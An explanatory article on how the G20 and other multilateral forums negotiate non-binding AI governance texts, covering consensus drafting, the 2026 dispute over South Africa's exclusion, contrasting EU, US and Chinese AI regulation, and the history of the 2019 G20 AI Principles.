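# The G20 and other multilateral forums in AI governance, and the politics of who attends

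## How the G20 works and what its texts can do

The Group of Twenty (G20) is an informal forum of large economies whose leaders meet once a year and normally issue a joint declaration, which carries political weight but no legal force. It began in 1999, after the Asian financial crisis, as a meeting of finance ministers and central bank governors. Its agenda has since spread to trade, health, climate and, from 2018, artificial intelligence (AI). Governments also write texts on AI in the G7, the United Nations and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a standard-setting body of mostly rich countries. The G20 is unusual among these because it includes the United States, China, India, Russia and the European Union, yet is small enough for its leaders to sit at one table. In 2025 and 2026 governments fell out over who attends. The United States boycotted the Johannesburg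 summit and then, as host of the Miami summit due on 14 and 15 December 2026, excluded South Africa.

### Members and origins

The G20 has 19 member countries: Argentina, Australia, Brazil, Canada, China, France, Germany, India, Indonesia, Italy, Japan, Mexico, Russia, Saudi Arabia, South Africa, South Korea, Türkiye, the United Kingdom and the United States. The other members are the European Union and the African Union, which joined in 2023 and is the only addition so far. Members account for about 85 per cent of world output and two-thirds of the world's people, according to the G20 website for South Africa's 2025 presidency. The presidency's *G20@20 Review Final Report* (2025), an assessment of the group's working methods that drew on a survey of members, puts the shares at roughly 80 and 60 per cent.

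No treaty set the G20's membership. *G20*, an explainer from the German broadcaster DW, relays the political economist Robert Wade's account that two deputies, Caio Koch-Weser for the German finance minister and Timothy Geithner for the American one, went through the world's countries one by one. They chose South Africa and left out Nigeria and Egypt. They then sent their list to the other G7 finance ministries, and the invitations followed. The G20 remained a finance meeting for nine years. Heads of government took it over in November 2008, when the financial crisis had become too large for their finance ministers to handle, and held their first summit in Washington.

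The G20's leaders have deliberately kept it informal. At Cannes in 2011 they called it "a Leader-led and informal group" and agreed that it should stay one. It has no charter, treaty or permanent secretariat. Each host sets up a temporary secretariat for its year, according to GPFI, the G20's partnership on financial inclusion. An article in G20 Mexico (2012) treated this informality as a weakness because the G20 is not a legal entity, has no formal body of rules and has no agreed penalties for members that break their promises.

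Twenty of the G20's 21 members answered the South African survey, and 80 per cent of them thought the group's present degree of informality appropriate. Some argued that members can agree on so much because their agreements are not binding. But 35 per cent of respondents rated the group ineffective at carrying out what it had agreed.

### One text through a year

The presidency is the member that hosts the G20 for a year, sets its agenda and issues the invitations. The 19 countries are divided into five groups of no more than four, and the presidency rotates from group to group. The two regional bodies are not in any group. The United States shares a group with Australia, Canada and Saudi Arabia. Leaders agreed on this rotation at Cannes, and it took effect with China's presidency in 2016.

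A host that wants the G20 to adopt a text on AI names AI as one of its priorities when its term starts in December, after consulting the other members. The G20 divides its work into two tracks. Finance ministers and central bank governors run the finance track, which covers matters such as tax, debt and banking rules. The sherpa track covers almost everything else, including AI. A sherpa is the official who negotiates the summit text on a leader's behalf.

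Officials from national ministries meet in working groups below the sherpas. By 2025 there were 15 of these groups in the sherpa track and another six in the finance track. The Digital Economy Working Group normally handles AI, though a host can add a temporary task force, as South Africa did in 2025 with one on AI, data governance and innovation. Guest countries and international organisations also attend, and the organisations often supply the papers that discussions start from.

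A working group's year often ends in a ministerial, a meeting of ministers on one subject that may issue its own statement. The sherpas, who oversee the negotiations all year according to the G20 presidency website, then decide how much of the ministers' work goes to the leaders. The Global Summitry Project's *About the G20* describes negotiating the leaders' declaration as a primary part of the sherpas' job. The text is usually nearly complete when the leaders arrive, and they adopt it at the summit.

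The best evidence on drafting comes from a separate survey of the ministries and central banks in the finance track. Drafts typically grow as the talks go on, and some respondents proposed that anyone who wants to add a sentence should offer a cut in exchange. Seventy-three per cent thought that drafting took too much time, and more than 80 per cent wanted to leave most of it to the deputies of their deputies. In the survey of the whole membership, 65 per cent rated in-person drafting sessions as effective, compared with only 35 per cent for online sessions. A government that sends nobody therefore misses the sessions that members consider most effective for drafting.

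Continuity between years depends on the troika of previous, current and next hosts. In 2025 these were Brazil, South Africa and the United States, and the same rule gives South Africa a place in 2026. The troika passes on unfinished work and experience but cannot overrule the sitting host. When some members proposed a larger role for it, many others objected that each presidency has the right to set its own agenda. Fewer than half of members thought that rotation and the troika had been effective in following up past commitments, so a text on AI that one host sponsors may have no sponsor the next year.

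### Consensus and the kinds of text

The G20 works by consensus, not by vote, so a text is adopted if no participating member formally objects. A government can let a text through without liking it or intending to act on it. Because any member present can object to any sentence, drafters tend to look for wording that everyone can accept. A government with doubts can also let the others go ahead and state that it does not support all or part of the result, which is called dissociation.

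The word "participating" matters because a member that stays away cannot block a text during negotiations, but can still deny afterwards that the others spoke for the whole G20. The G20 has no charter to settle such a dispute by fixing how many members must be present.

The panel of experts that advised on the South African review defended consensus, arguing that leaders are more likely to carry out decisions they all see as their own. In the survey, however, 45 per cent of members rated the G20 effective at building consensus on policy, and 20 per cent rated it effective at reaching decisions that lead to action. Three-quarters thought its effectiveness had declined over time, and a majority blamed geopolitical tension, an agenda that had grown too large and poor continuity between hosts.

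The authority of a G20 document depends on who adopts it. The leaders' declaration ranks highest because heads of state or government, or their representatives, adopt it. A ministerial statement also needs consensus, but only among the ministers responsible for one subject, and leaders may later endorse, weaken or ignore it.

Leaders can also annex a longer document to their declaration. In the G20's *Cannes Summit final declaration* (2011), they endorsed and annexed the conclusions their labour ministers had reached a few weeks earlier, giving a ministerial text the leaders' backing. The verb matters because, in diplomatic usage, taking note of a document does not imply approval. Leaders endorsed a set of tourism guidelines in 2021 but only "took note of" a tourism roadmap in 2023.

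A chair's summary, sometimes called a chair's statement, is the host's own account, and the other members cannot be held to it. The host can issue one when members cannot agree on a joint text, and can record both what they agreed on and where they split. Some finance officials also saw it as a way to show what the great majority wanted when a few members refused to join. Others warned that hosts who rely on summaries too often will damage the group's credibility as a place where governments reach agreement. A summary may well be more informative than a joint text, because the host does not have to smooth over the disagreement.

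### What a non-binding text can do

No court enforces a G20 declaration, so its effects depend on what governments and international organisations do afterwards. The most solid results have come where leaders gave a job to a body with staff. They created the Financial Stability Board at their London summit in 2009 to coordinate work on financial stability, and 85 per cent of members later counted it among the G20's most effective financial initiatives. The G20 and the OECD began a joint project in 2013 to stop companies from shifting profits to low-tax countries. A package of measures followed in 2015 and a wider agreement in 2021. Leaders also asked the OECD, the World Trade Organization and the UN's trade and development body to report regularly on new trade barriers, so that outsiders could check whether each government kept its promise not to raise any.

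The organisations have their own reasons to accept such work. The Conversation's *What makes the G20 a force for global good* points out that they depend, to varying degrees, on G20 governments for money and political support.

A text can also supply wording that a national regulator can cite to justify a rule on AI, since the country's own government and its main trading partners have already accepted it. This is the main claim for the G20 AI Principles, a non-binding text on trustworthy AI that ministers adopted in 2019 and drew from the OECD's principles. In the survey, 75 per cent of members named the G20 principles among the group's most effective digital initiatives. Only two members mentioned an influence on national policies, and they credited it to the principles together with a Japanese-sponsored idea about cross-border data flows. When asked about the G20's digital work as a whole,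 95 per cent of members chose a favourable answer, but none chose "very effective".

These governments are rating a group they belong to, so their scores are probably generous. Even so, only 35 per cent reported that G20 outcomes had informed their domestic policy significantly, while 55 per cent answered "somewhat" and 10 per cent "very little". Seventy per cent gave strong political will the highest mark as a reason commitments are carried out, and none gave that mark to peer pressure and public scrutiny. This suggests that G20 texts help governments that already want to act but do little to persuade others.

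### Invitations and exclusion

G20 leaders agreed in writing at Seoul in 2010 that a host should invite no more than five non-member countries, at least two of them African. Hosts have not kept to this limit. The G20 Research Group at the University of Toronto lists 20 guest leaders at the 2025 Johannesburg summit, eight of them from countries that had also taken part in the sherpa process. It lists one member, the United States, as absent.

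The G20 appears to have no rule on excluding members. The South African review's passage on membership describes how the African Union joined and reports that several members want a clear and formal process for future applications, but it mentions no way to remove a member. The closest thing to a rulebook is a "Living Document" on working practices, a set of flexible guidelines that sherpas drew up in 2012. The twelve topics that the review lists from it begin with participation and membership, including guidance on inviting non-members and international organisations, but do not include expulsion or a host's refusal to invite a member. That no written rule exists is a fairly safe inference from these descriptions, and such guidelines would not bind a host anyway.

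Governments that object to an exclusion have therefore argued from principle. In March 2014, when Russia's place at that year's summit in Brisbane was in doubt, the foreign ministers of Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa replied that the G20 belongs to all its members equally. Their statement exists in two official versions. In the copy on the South African foreign ministry's site, the ministers say that no state alone could determine the group's "nature and character" (BRICS, 2014). In the copy on an Indian government site, they say more bluntly that no state could exclude another from the summit (BRICS, 2014).

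South Africa's envoy in New Delhi, Anil Sooklal, made the same argument for his own country in ANI's *South Africa Envoy Criticizes US Over G20 Exclusion* (2026). The Cannes declaration gives this view some support, since leaders reaffirmed there that the major economies meet "on an equal footing". But the declaration is not binding, and the G20 has no body that could rule on what the phrase requires. The host sends the invitations and controls entry to the venue. South Africa could therefore do little beyond protest when Washington dropped it from the Miami list, added Poland and barred South African officials from attending, as reported in The Rio Times' *US Drops South Africa From G20 Invites* (2026) and Imray's *Why the Trump administration has barred South Africa from the G20 summit* (2026).

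### Other forums

Other forums that take up AI differ from the G20 in whom they admit and how they decide. BRICS grew out of the five countries behind the 2014 statement and now also has a tier of partner countries, including Uganda and Uzbekistan (BRICS, 2025). The AI summit series began at Bletchley Park in England in 2023 and continued in Seoul, Paris and New Delhi.

| Forum | Membership | Decision rule |
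|---|---|---|
| G7 | Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States; the European Union also takes part | Consensus |
| BRICS | Brazil, Russia, India, China, South Africa and later entrants, plus partner countries | Consensus |
| APEC (Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation) | 21 Pacific Rim economies, including the United States, China and Russia | Consensus |
| OECD | Nearly 40 mostly high-income countries | Mutual agreement; a member may abstain |
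| UN General Assembly | All 193 UN member states | One vote each, by simple majority or by two-thirds on important questions; many resolutions pass without a vote |
| AI summit series | No fixed membership; the host invites | No vote; each government decides whether to sign |

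## Why consensus produces general language on AI

The governments that write G20 texts on AI disagree about whether AI needs laws of its own. The European Union has passed an AI law and can fine companies that break it. The United States relies mostly on voluntary agreements with AI companies, while China controls what AI services may show the public. For India, Brazil and many African governments, access to computing power is at least as urgent as regulation. A text they all accept has to avoid these differences or use wording general enough to cover them.

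### How the main members regulate AI

The EU's AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages until August 2028. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* lists bans on a few practices first, in February 2025. Duties for providers of general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots, followed that August. The Commission gained the power to enforce those duties on 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, examine a model and order a provider to reduce a risk. It can also fine providers up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). Providers that had put a model on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, as the Future of Privacy Forum's timeline (2026) shows.

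The EU has also given companies more time. In July 2026 it amended the Act through the AI Omnibus regulation, which took effect six days before many of the rules on high-risk systems were due to apply. The affected systems include those for employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, according to National Law Review. Their providers now have until 2 December 2027 to comply, and makers of products that contain AI, such as medical devices, have until 2 August 2028. One reason for the delay, according to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*, was that companies needed technical standards to work from before the requirements began. The amendment also bans, from 2 December 2026, systems that generate non-consensual sexual images or child sexual abuse material, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules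 and new transparency requirements*.

American federal policy aims for few rules on AI. In December 2025 President Trump issued an executive order favouring a "minimally burdensome" national framework over a patchwork of state laws, according to the National Governors Association's *In Summary*. On 20 March 2026 the White House followed with proposals for Congress, which CSET's *A new framework to create alignment on national AI legislation* describes as its first AI document to go beyond broad strategy. The proposals would override state AI laws and create no new regulators, according to the summary in *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026), an entry in the AGORA database of AI policy documents. In June a Republican and a Democrat in the House published a draft bill that would override state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes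 three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

The US government wants early access to the strongest models, but it asks companies for this access rather than requiring it. In the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order of 2 June, Trump told several agencies to design a voluntary framework for models with advanced cyber capabilities. Developers can give the government access for up to 30 days before they release such a model to other trusted partners. The order states that nothing in this part authorises mandatory licensing or preclearance. Officials finalised the framework in August but had not published it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

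Officials had circulated a draft order for a stronger measure, a self-regulatory organisation of companies that build frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models), but the plan stalled, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*. On 29 September the White House announced another executive order and an accord with the industry. The vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*). On 3 December officials and company leaders set deadlines for four of the accord's goals, including hiring outside safety auditors by the end of the month. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) reports that the accord is still non-binding.

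China's rules bind companies before launch and deal mainly with content. Since August 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the public have had to keep its output in line with "core socialist values". If a service could sway public opinion, its provider must also pass a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities. Since September 2025, providers have also had to label AI-generated text, images, sound and video. National standards committees supply technical detail, such as how to check training data.

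India, Brazil and the African Union do not agree on how strict AI law should be, but all of them stand to gain from wording on access and capacity. India chose in its November 2025 guidelines to rely on existing laws for now, and it subsidises computing power for researchers and start-ups. Brazil's Senate passed a bill in December 2024 that sorts AI systems by risk, much as the EU does. The African Union's 2024 continental strategy concentrates on development, including skills, data and computing infrastructure.

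### Where the positions conflict

| Point of conflict | European Union | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| New regulators | Has set up an AI Office in the Commission | White House proposals exclude them | Uses existing agencies, above all the internet regulator |
| Binding duties before release | Checks on high-risk systems, from December 2027 | None; early government access is voluntary | Security assessment and filing for many public services |
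| Role of the UN | Supports UN talks alongside its own law | Rejects international control of AI | Wants the UN to be the main channel for standards |
| Open models, which anyone can download and adapt | Lighter duties for many of them | Promotes American ones | Promotes them as a way to narrow the digital divide |
| Human-rights wording | Names fundamental rights among the purposes of its law | Stresses free speech | Stresses sovereignty and development |

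Different countries agree on different issues. The EU and China both impose duties before release, though for different reasons. The United States and China both promote open models, but Trump's June order also aims to protect American intellectual property from "theft by adversaries". US officials could read a G20 sentence praising openness as a request to share technology with rivals.

The split over the UN's role is sharper. At the G20 innovation ministers' meeting in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, in September 2026, China's vice commerce minister, Jiang Chenghua, asked members to support the UN as the main channel for AI standards. Jiang also said open source was part of AI's nature, according to Yicai's *二十国集团创新部长会议在美国北卡罗来纳州举行* (2026). A year earlier, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected centralised control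 of AI by international bodies.

Ministers dealt with several of these disputes by leaving them out. The G20's *Innovation Ministerial Statement* from Chapel Hill does not mention the UN, open-source models or human rights. It does mention "fundamental freedoms", a phrase that sounds narrower than "human rights" and has no settled list of the freedoms it covers in G20 texts.

### A worked example of the bargaining

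Political scientists typically analyse decisions that several parties can block in terms of veto players. Tsebelis (1995), in *Decision Making in Political Systems*, defined a veto player as an individual or collective actor whose agreement is necessary to change the status quo. In *Veto Players*, Tsebelis developed the theory's main prediction that large changes become harder as the number of veto players grows or their positions move further apart. Tsebelis was comparing national political systems, but a G20 summit has the same structure because any member present can object.

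In a simple example, the strictness of AI rules runs from 0, where companies face no rules, to 10, where every powerful model needs a licence. The existing position is 2. Members A, B and C prefer 1, 4 and 8, and each accepts a text only if it is at least as close to its preference as the existing position is.

| Member | Preferred text | Distance from the existing position | Texts it accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
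| A | 1 | 1 | 0 to 2 |
| B | 4 | 2 | 2 to 6 |
| C | 8 | 6 | 2 and above |

Only 2, the existing position, falls in all three ranges, so the talks change nothing. C wants something far from 2, but even if C left, A and B would still have only 2 in common. Because 2 lies between what A wants and what B wants, any move makes one of them worse off.

Now suppose A stays away. Anything from 2 to 6 can pass. If B writes the draft, it will propose 4, its own favourite. If C writes it, C will propose 6, the strictest text B would accept. So the power to propose matters as well as the power to refuse, and in the G20 the presidency usually writes the draft. A textbook chapter, also called *Veto Players*, lists the number of players, their preferences and proposal power as what one needs to know about a political system.

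The stricter text no longer covers A. This matters more if A is home to many of the companies that build frontier AI, because a text at 6 that leaves A out may then do less than a text at 2 that includes it. A government's absence also makes a stricter text possible only if that government was blocking it. On regulation, the United States' position is somewhat like A's. It was absent from Johannesburg in November 2025, when leaders adopted a declaration on solidarity, equality and sustainability (G20, 2025).

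The outcome also depends on the starting point. If there were no existing position, the scale would start at 0, and A would accept anything from 0 to 2, B anything from 0 to 8 and C anything at all. A text could then pass, but at no more than 2, because A would reject anything higher. This probably better describes a G20 that takes up AI for the first time. Members can agree on something, but it stays close to what the least ambitious government wants.

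Something similar has happened to EU treaties, which governments can change only by unanimity. Koenig and Finke (2007) argue that the union's growth from 15 to 25 members made reform by ordinary bargaining especially unlikely. The governments changed the drafting method in 2002 by calling a convention under the former French president Valéry Giscard d'Estaing, which presented a draft constitution within two years. The new method helped get the text through the negotiators, but every country still had to ratify it, and French and Dutch voters rejected it in 2005.

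### Where the example breaks down

In *Institutionen und Vetospieler*, Ganghof and Schulze set out the assumptions behind the pure form of the theory: everyone with a veto must agree, all of them have full information, and each has one ideal outcome and tries to get as close to it as possible. The example rests on two more assumptions, that strictness is the only issue and that refusing carries no penalty.

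The numbers for A, B and C are invented. Ganghof (2003) distinguishes studies that assume what veto players want from those that try to measure it. Measuring it at the G20 would be hard because negotiators gain from seeming less flexible than they are.

Governments also bargain over several subjects at once, which can break a deadlock. Suppose that B and C want to move the text from 2 to 3. That puts it one point further from A's preference and one point closer to B's and C's. If B and C can offer A a paragraph on another subject that A values at more than one point, and that leaves each of them worse off by less than one, all three gain overall. The Chapel Hill statement left plenty of room for such trades because it covers six subjects, including workforce skills, intellectual property and supply chains, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *G20 Innovation Ministerial Concludes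 with Consensus Statement* (2026). Developing countries got a sentence on building capacity, and the United States got one against "unnecessary data localization mandates", rules that force companies to keep data inside a country. The theory is less exact when governments bargain over several issues. *Veto players in presidential regimes* explains that models of this kind predict how likely a change is, not which text will emerge.

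Vague wording is a bigger problem for the example, because a vague sentence has no single position on the scale. Ministers at Chapel Hill, for instance, used the word "proportionate" to describe good policy. A can read "proportionate rules" as a 1 and C can read the same words as an 8, so both accept the sentence, although no exact position above 2 would satisfy them both.

Finally, A gives up very little by agreeing to a text that binds nobody. If the text had the force of law, moving from 2 to 4 would leave A two points worse off. If A sees only a one-in-ten chance that the text will ever affect what it does, its expected loss is 0.2 points. Being blamed for a failed summit could easily be worse. G20 members therefore agree more often than the example predicts, but for the same reason their agreement is weaker evidence of what they will do. B and C have gained only a tenth of what the text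 appears to give them.

### Wording that lets opponents sign

The simplest drafting device is a condition that each government applies for itself. At Chapel Hill ministers supported "sector-specific, risk-based approaches" to the deployment of technology, but only "where appropriate". The EU can cite this in support of its AI Act, which ranks systems by risk, and the United States can cite it in support of leaving AI to the agencies that already oversee medicine, aviation or finance. Neither has to call the other wrong, because the sentence does not specify who decides what is appropriate.

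"National circumstances" works in much the same way but also lets a government justify doing less than its neighbours by pointing to its income, its legal system or the state of its industry. The statement uses the phrase alongside "different levels of development", which helps poorer members, and "applicable legal frameworks", which protects any member with a law it does not want to change, such as a European privacy rule or a Chinese content rule.

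The word "voluntary" lets governments include a subject in the text without accepting a duty. In one sentence on workforce skills, ministers promised voluntary partnerships with companies and universities, voluntary international cooperation and voluntary knowledge sharing. A developing country can cite that sentence as G20 support for sharing knowledge, even though a country whose companies own most of the knowledge has not agreed to hand over any of it.

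Qualifiers of this kind do not come only from the United States. Under South Africa's presidency, the G20's research ministers (2025) backed open innovation "on mutually agreed terms", which also lets the owner of a technology refuse to share it.

Drafters can also record a disagreement without resolving it. A leaders' declaration can state what "most members" think, which lets the majority express its view without committing the minority to it. At Bali in 2022, leaders wrote that most members strongly condemned the war in Ukraine and that there were other views. The Chapel Hill ministers did something similar, though less explicitly, on copyright. Rights holders want AI companies to ask for consent before training on protected works, while AI companies want to rely on exceptions to copyright. The ministers named both doctrines in one sentence, said they played a critical role "in some members'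 jurisdictions" and left the question to each country's legal process.

The choice of verbs also helps keep the language general. Ministers wrote "we will" about uncontroversial matters such as digital literacy, skills and talking to the private sector. On intellectual property they mostly "recognize", and on supply chains they mostly "seek". For earlier G20 work on AI, including the G20 AI Principles of 2019, they use "acknowledge", which is weaker than "reaffirm". The reference is still useful to some members because the 2019 principles ask those who build and use AI to respect human rights and democratic values. A government that wanted human-rights wording can say that the statement refers to it, while others avoided having to write it again.

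A phrase can even remain while its meaning changes. Jiang asked for an "open, fair and non-discriminatory" global system of standards. In the statement, nearly the same adjectives describe the market competition that standards should foster. China and the United States could both be partly satisfied with that sentence, although it mentions neither a shared system of standards nor a role for the UN.

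### Whether such texts are empty

Critics of G20 language can test whether a rule has content by asking if any possible conduct would break it. The EU, which fines companies under a detailed statute, and the United States, which asks them for voluntary cooperation, both signed the Chapel Hill statement without changing their policies. American officials presented this as a strength. Kratsios said that the Carolina Principles, which ministers adopted at the same meeting, could work "within any legal system", according to IANS's *G20 seals pact on new emerging technologies principles* (2026). He had also said that adopting them did not mean harmonising laws or standardising regulators, according to Gökkoyun's *ABD'den G20 üyelerine teknolojide "ortak ilke" çağrısı* (2026). If the principles fit every legal system, they do not oblige any country to change its own.

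The negotiation itself suggests that general language matters, since governments would hardly spend months on words they thought worthless. The United States came to Chapel Hill to persuade members to avoid new rules for AI, according to Geo News' *US urges hands-off approach to AI regulation at G20 tech meeting* (2026). In prepared remarks seen by Reuters, Kratsios spoke of countries agreeing to "reserve" new regulation for novel considerations, GDN Online reported. In the G20's *The Carolina Principles for Emerging Technologies* (2026), ministers only "aim to" "focus" new regulation on such considerations. This wording leaves a government like the EU more room to defend a broad AI law. Even so, the United States obtained a sentence that its companies can quote against new rules in any of the countries that signed.

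The more important dispute is whether soft wording later turns into rules. Thierer (2022) argues in *Governing Emerging Technology in an Age of Policy Fragmentation and Disequilibrium* that informal and experimental "soft law" has become the normal way to govern new technology. Some opponents of regulation fear this. Townhall's *Schumer's Misguided Plan to Hand AI Regulation to the Administrative State* (2024) quotes the policy analyst Kristian Stout, who warned that America's AI Safety Institute could turn from a standards body into a de facto regulator. The Trump administration renamed and redirected the institute the following year, so the warning has not come true there. Both arguments also concern guidance backed by a national agency, whereas no such agency backs a G20 text.

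The best example of international wording that became law is the OECD's definition of an AI system. EU legislators modelled the AI Act's definition closely on it so that companies would not face a different definition in each market. A definition is easy to borrow because it establishes what a term means without imposing obligations. The G20 deserves a small share of the credit at most. It gave the OECD's principles a wider audience, including China and Russia, but the OECD's staff and members wrote and updated the definition.

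Negotiators can also take wording for a G20 text from existing law. Ministers at Chapel Hill agreed that standards and regulations should avoid "creating unnecessary obstacles to international trade". That phrase has been in a binding World Trade Organization agreement since 1995, so it added nothing to what most of their governments had already committed to.

Technical standards are the most likely way for voluntary G20 language to gain legal effect. Under the AI Act, a company that follows the EU's official standards is presumed to meet the matching legal requirements, and the EU postponed its high-risk rules partly because those standards were late. If a sentence in a G20 statement led a standards body to adopt a particular test for AI models, that test could end up governing companies in Europe, even if every government had called the sentence voluntary. At Chapel Hill, ministers devoted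 a whole section of their statement to AI and standards but did not ask any organisation to write a standard.

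## The G20 before 2025: first AI principles and first disputes over attendance

G20 leaders first mentioned AI at the Buenos Aires summit in December 2018, in a single sentence. Their ministers later adopted the G20 AI Principles, and by the Rio de Janeiro summit in November 2024 the leaders were writing a long passage about AI. Members also disagreed over attendance in these years, mostly because of Russia's war in Ukraine. Those disputes changed what leaders wrote about the war from one summit to the next but had little visible effect on what they wrote about AI.

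### A first sentence in 2018

In the G20's Buenos Aires declaration (2018), leaders promised to "continue our work on artificial intelligence, emerging technologies and new business platforms", but they set no goal for AI and asked nobody to report back on it. The promise closes a paragraph on the digital economy that also covers small firms, consumer protection and data flows. Officials had discussed the digital economy since China's presidency in 2016, and digital ministers had met in 2017 and 2018.

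G20 members had trouble agreeing on anything that year. TUAC (2018), the body that represents trade unions at the OECD, called the existence of a declaration the summit's major outcome, because members disagreed over trade and climate and other meetings that year had failed. On climate, the drafters gave each side its own paragraph. Members that had signed the Paris Agreement called it irreversible, and in the next paragraph the United States dissociated itself by repeating its decision to withdraw. The passage on AI needed no such split, because no government had a reason to object to more discussion.

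### What the 2019 principles ask

Under Japan's presidency, the trade and digital economy ministers of all G20 members met at Tsukuba on 8 and 9 June 2019 and attached a set of AI principles to their joint statement. *Result of the G20 Ibaraki-Tsukuba Ministerial Meeting on Trade and Digital Economy*, from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, counts this as the G20's first agreement on AI principles.

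The G20's annex of AI principles (2019) has two sections. The first sets out five principles, mostly for "AI actors". The OECD uses this term for anyone with an active role in an AI system's life, so it covers a hospital or bank that runs a system as well as the company that built it. The second section makes five recommendations to governments.

| Addressed to | Subject | What they should do |
|---|---|---|
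| Everyone involved in or affected by AI | Inclusive growth and well-being | Pursue uses of AI that benefit people and the planet, for instance by reducing inequality |
| AI actors | Human-centred values and fairness | Respect the rule of law, human rights and democratic values; build in safeguards, such as room for a human to decide |
| AI actors | Transparency and explainability | Make people aware when they are dealing with AI; give those it harms enough plain information to challenge the result |
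| AI actors | Robustness, security and safety | Keep systems safe in normal use and foreseeable misuse; keep data and decisions traceable; manage risks at every phase |
| AI actors | Accountability | Answer for the working of their systems and for respecting the other principles |
| Governments | Research and development | Consider long-term public investment and open datasets |
| Governments | Digital ecosystem | Foster infrastructure and ways to share data and AI knowledge |
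| Governments | Policy environment | Consider controlled settings for testing AI; review rules so that they encourage innovation and competition |
| Governments | Skills and jobs | Train people to use AI and support workers who lose their jobs to it |
| Governments | International cooperation | Work together in the OECD and elsewhere; promote shared technical standards and comparable measurements |

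Some of these requests are fairly specific. Under the transparency principle, a bank that uses AI to refuse a loan should explain the factors behind the refusal in terms the applicant can understand. The safety principle is looser. Systems should not pose an "unreasonable safety risk", but the annex doesn't set a test for what is unreasonable or make anyone responsible for deciding. Where a country has no law on this, the company that built the system decides.

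### What ministers took from the OECD

A footnote to the annex credits the OECD, whose members had adopted their own recommendation on AI on 22 May 2019, 18 days before the Tsukuba statement. The ministers copied its five principles and five recommendations almost word for word but left out most of the surrounding text. The OECD's document defines its main terms, asks governments that adhere to it to promote and implement the principles, and instructs a committee to monitor progress and report within five years. The G20 annex has no definitions and no provision for monitoring, so the *2021 G20 Rome Summit Interim Compliance Report* (Dawe, Dobson and Ignatov, 2022) had to use the OECD's definition of an AI system.

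The ministers also added their own distinction between the two sections of the annex. In its opening sentence, the G20 "supports" the first section's principles for AI developers and users but only "takes note of" the second section's recommendations for governments.

Several observers overstated the G20's support for the AI principles. Digital Watch headlined its report *G20 Digital Economy Ministers endorse AI principles*, and Informa Connect's *OECD Recommendation and G20 Ministerial Statement on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) described the ministers as endorsing the OECD's recommendation as well. The leaders met at Osaka three weeks after the ministers, and ITUC, the international trade union confederation, reported that they too had endorsed the principles. In the G20's Osaka declaration (2019), the leaders said they "welcome" the principles, which expresses approval but commits nobody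 to apply them. In the same sentence they did "commit" to a human-centred approach to AI, but they did not define the phrase.

### Why China, Russia and the United States could accept them

Thirteen of the G20's 19 countries had already accepted the principles in May 2019 through the OECD's recommendation. Eleven of them, including the United States, were OECD members, while Argentina and Brazil had adhered as non-members. The G20 version therefore added six countries: China, India, Indonesia, Russia, Saudi Arabia and South Africa.

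The first section, the one that ministers supported, includes the reference to "human rights and democratic values". This seems the hardest part for China and Russia to accept, but both governments already described themselves in similar terms. The Chinese Communist Party lists democracy among its core socialist values, and Russia's constitution calls the country a democratic state. The sentence also applies to AI actors, not states. A ministry that runs an AI system is arguably an AI actor too, but the annex does not specify this.

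The second section is milder in tone but concerns governments more directly. It recommends that they cooperate in the OECD, to which neither China nor Russia belongs, and that they review their own regulations. This is probably why it received the weaker verb. If so, governments were more willing to adopt a common vocabulary than to let others advise them on domestic policy.

Qualifiers gave further protection, since safeguards should be "appropriate to the context" and governments should share knowledge "as appropriate". In the G20's Tsukuba ministerial statement (2019), ministers called the principles non-binding and wrote that their wider digital work would take account of "national needs, priorities and circumstances". The United States and China were in a tariff war at the time, and an AI text on these terms let both show that they could still agree on something.

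Ministers at the meeting struggled to agree on trade. A briefing for FPCJ (2019), the Foreign Press Center Japan, listed as one result that no country had walked out. The Japanese chairs put the sharpest disagreements in a separate chairs' statement, reproduced in Ibaraki prefecture's record of the meeting, and reported there that "many Ministers" had serious concerns about trade tensions. Even in the joint statement, only "many members" wanted stronger rules on industrial subsidies. Maruyama (2019) reported in *G20 leaders' joint declaration again omits 'protectionism'* that the leaders at Osaka had again left out the word "protectionism". Every government present could accept the AI paragraphs in full, without qualifiers such as "many members" or omissions of that kind.

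### Riyadh and Rome: from discussion to implementation

In 2020, under Saudi Arabia's presidency, G20 digital ministers agreed on a slightly firmer text. In the declaration reproduced by Eye of Riyadh's *G20 Digital Economy Ministers agree to realize digital technologies*, they wrote that "we each commit to advance" the G20 AI Principles, though "in accordance with national priorities". They also said they supported the principles, "including" both sections, which may mean that they now backed the recommendations to governments they had only noted a year earlier. But "including" follows a reference to the OECD's principles and may apply to those instead.

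Ministers also attached examples of what members were doing at home. According to Digital Watch's *G20 Digital Ministers reiterate commitment to promoting human-centred AI*, the examples fall under the five headings of the second section, such as research funding and job training. The follow-up to the annex was therefore organized around the section with weaker support. That section was easier to report on, because a ministry can list a research grant more readily than it can show that companies respect human dignity.

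The leaders did less at the Riyadh summit, which they held online because of the pandemic. The G20's *Leaders' Declaration* (2020) contains one sentence on AI, in which they promised to promote discussions "to advance innovation and a human-centered approach" and took note of the examples. At Osaka, they had committed to a human-centred approach itself. They did not reaffirm the principles, which the declaration mentions only in the title of the document that contains the examples.

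In 2021, under Italy's presidency, G20 leaders wrote in Rome that they "will advance the implementation of the G20 AI Principles", the first time they had promised to carry them out. They tied the promise to the needs of small firms and start-ups, to encourage competition, innovation, diversity and inclusion. In an interim assessment, Dawe and colleagues judged that half of the members had kept the promise only in part.

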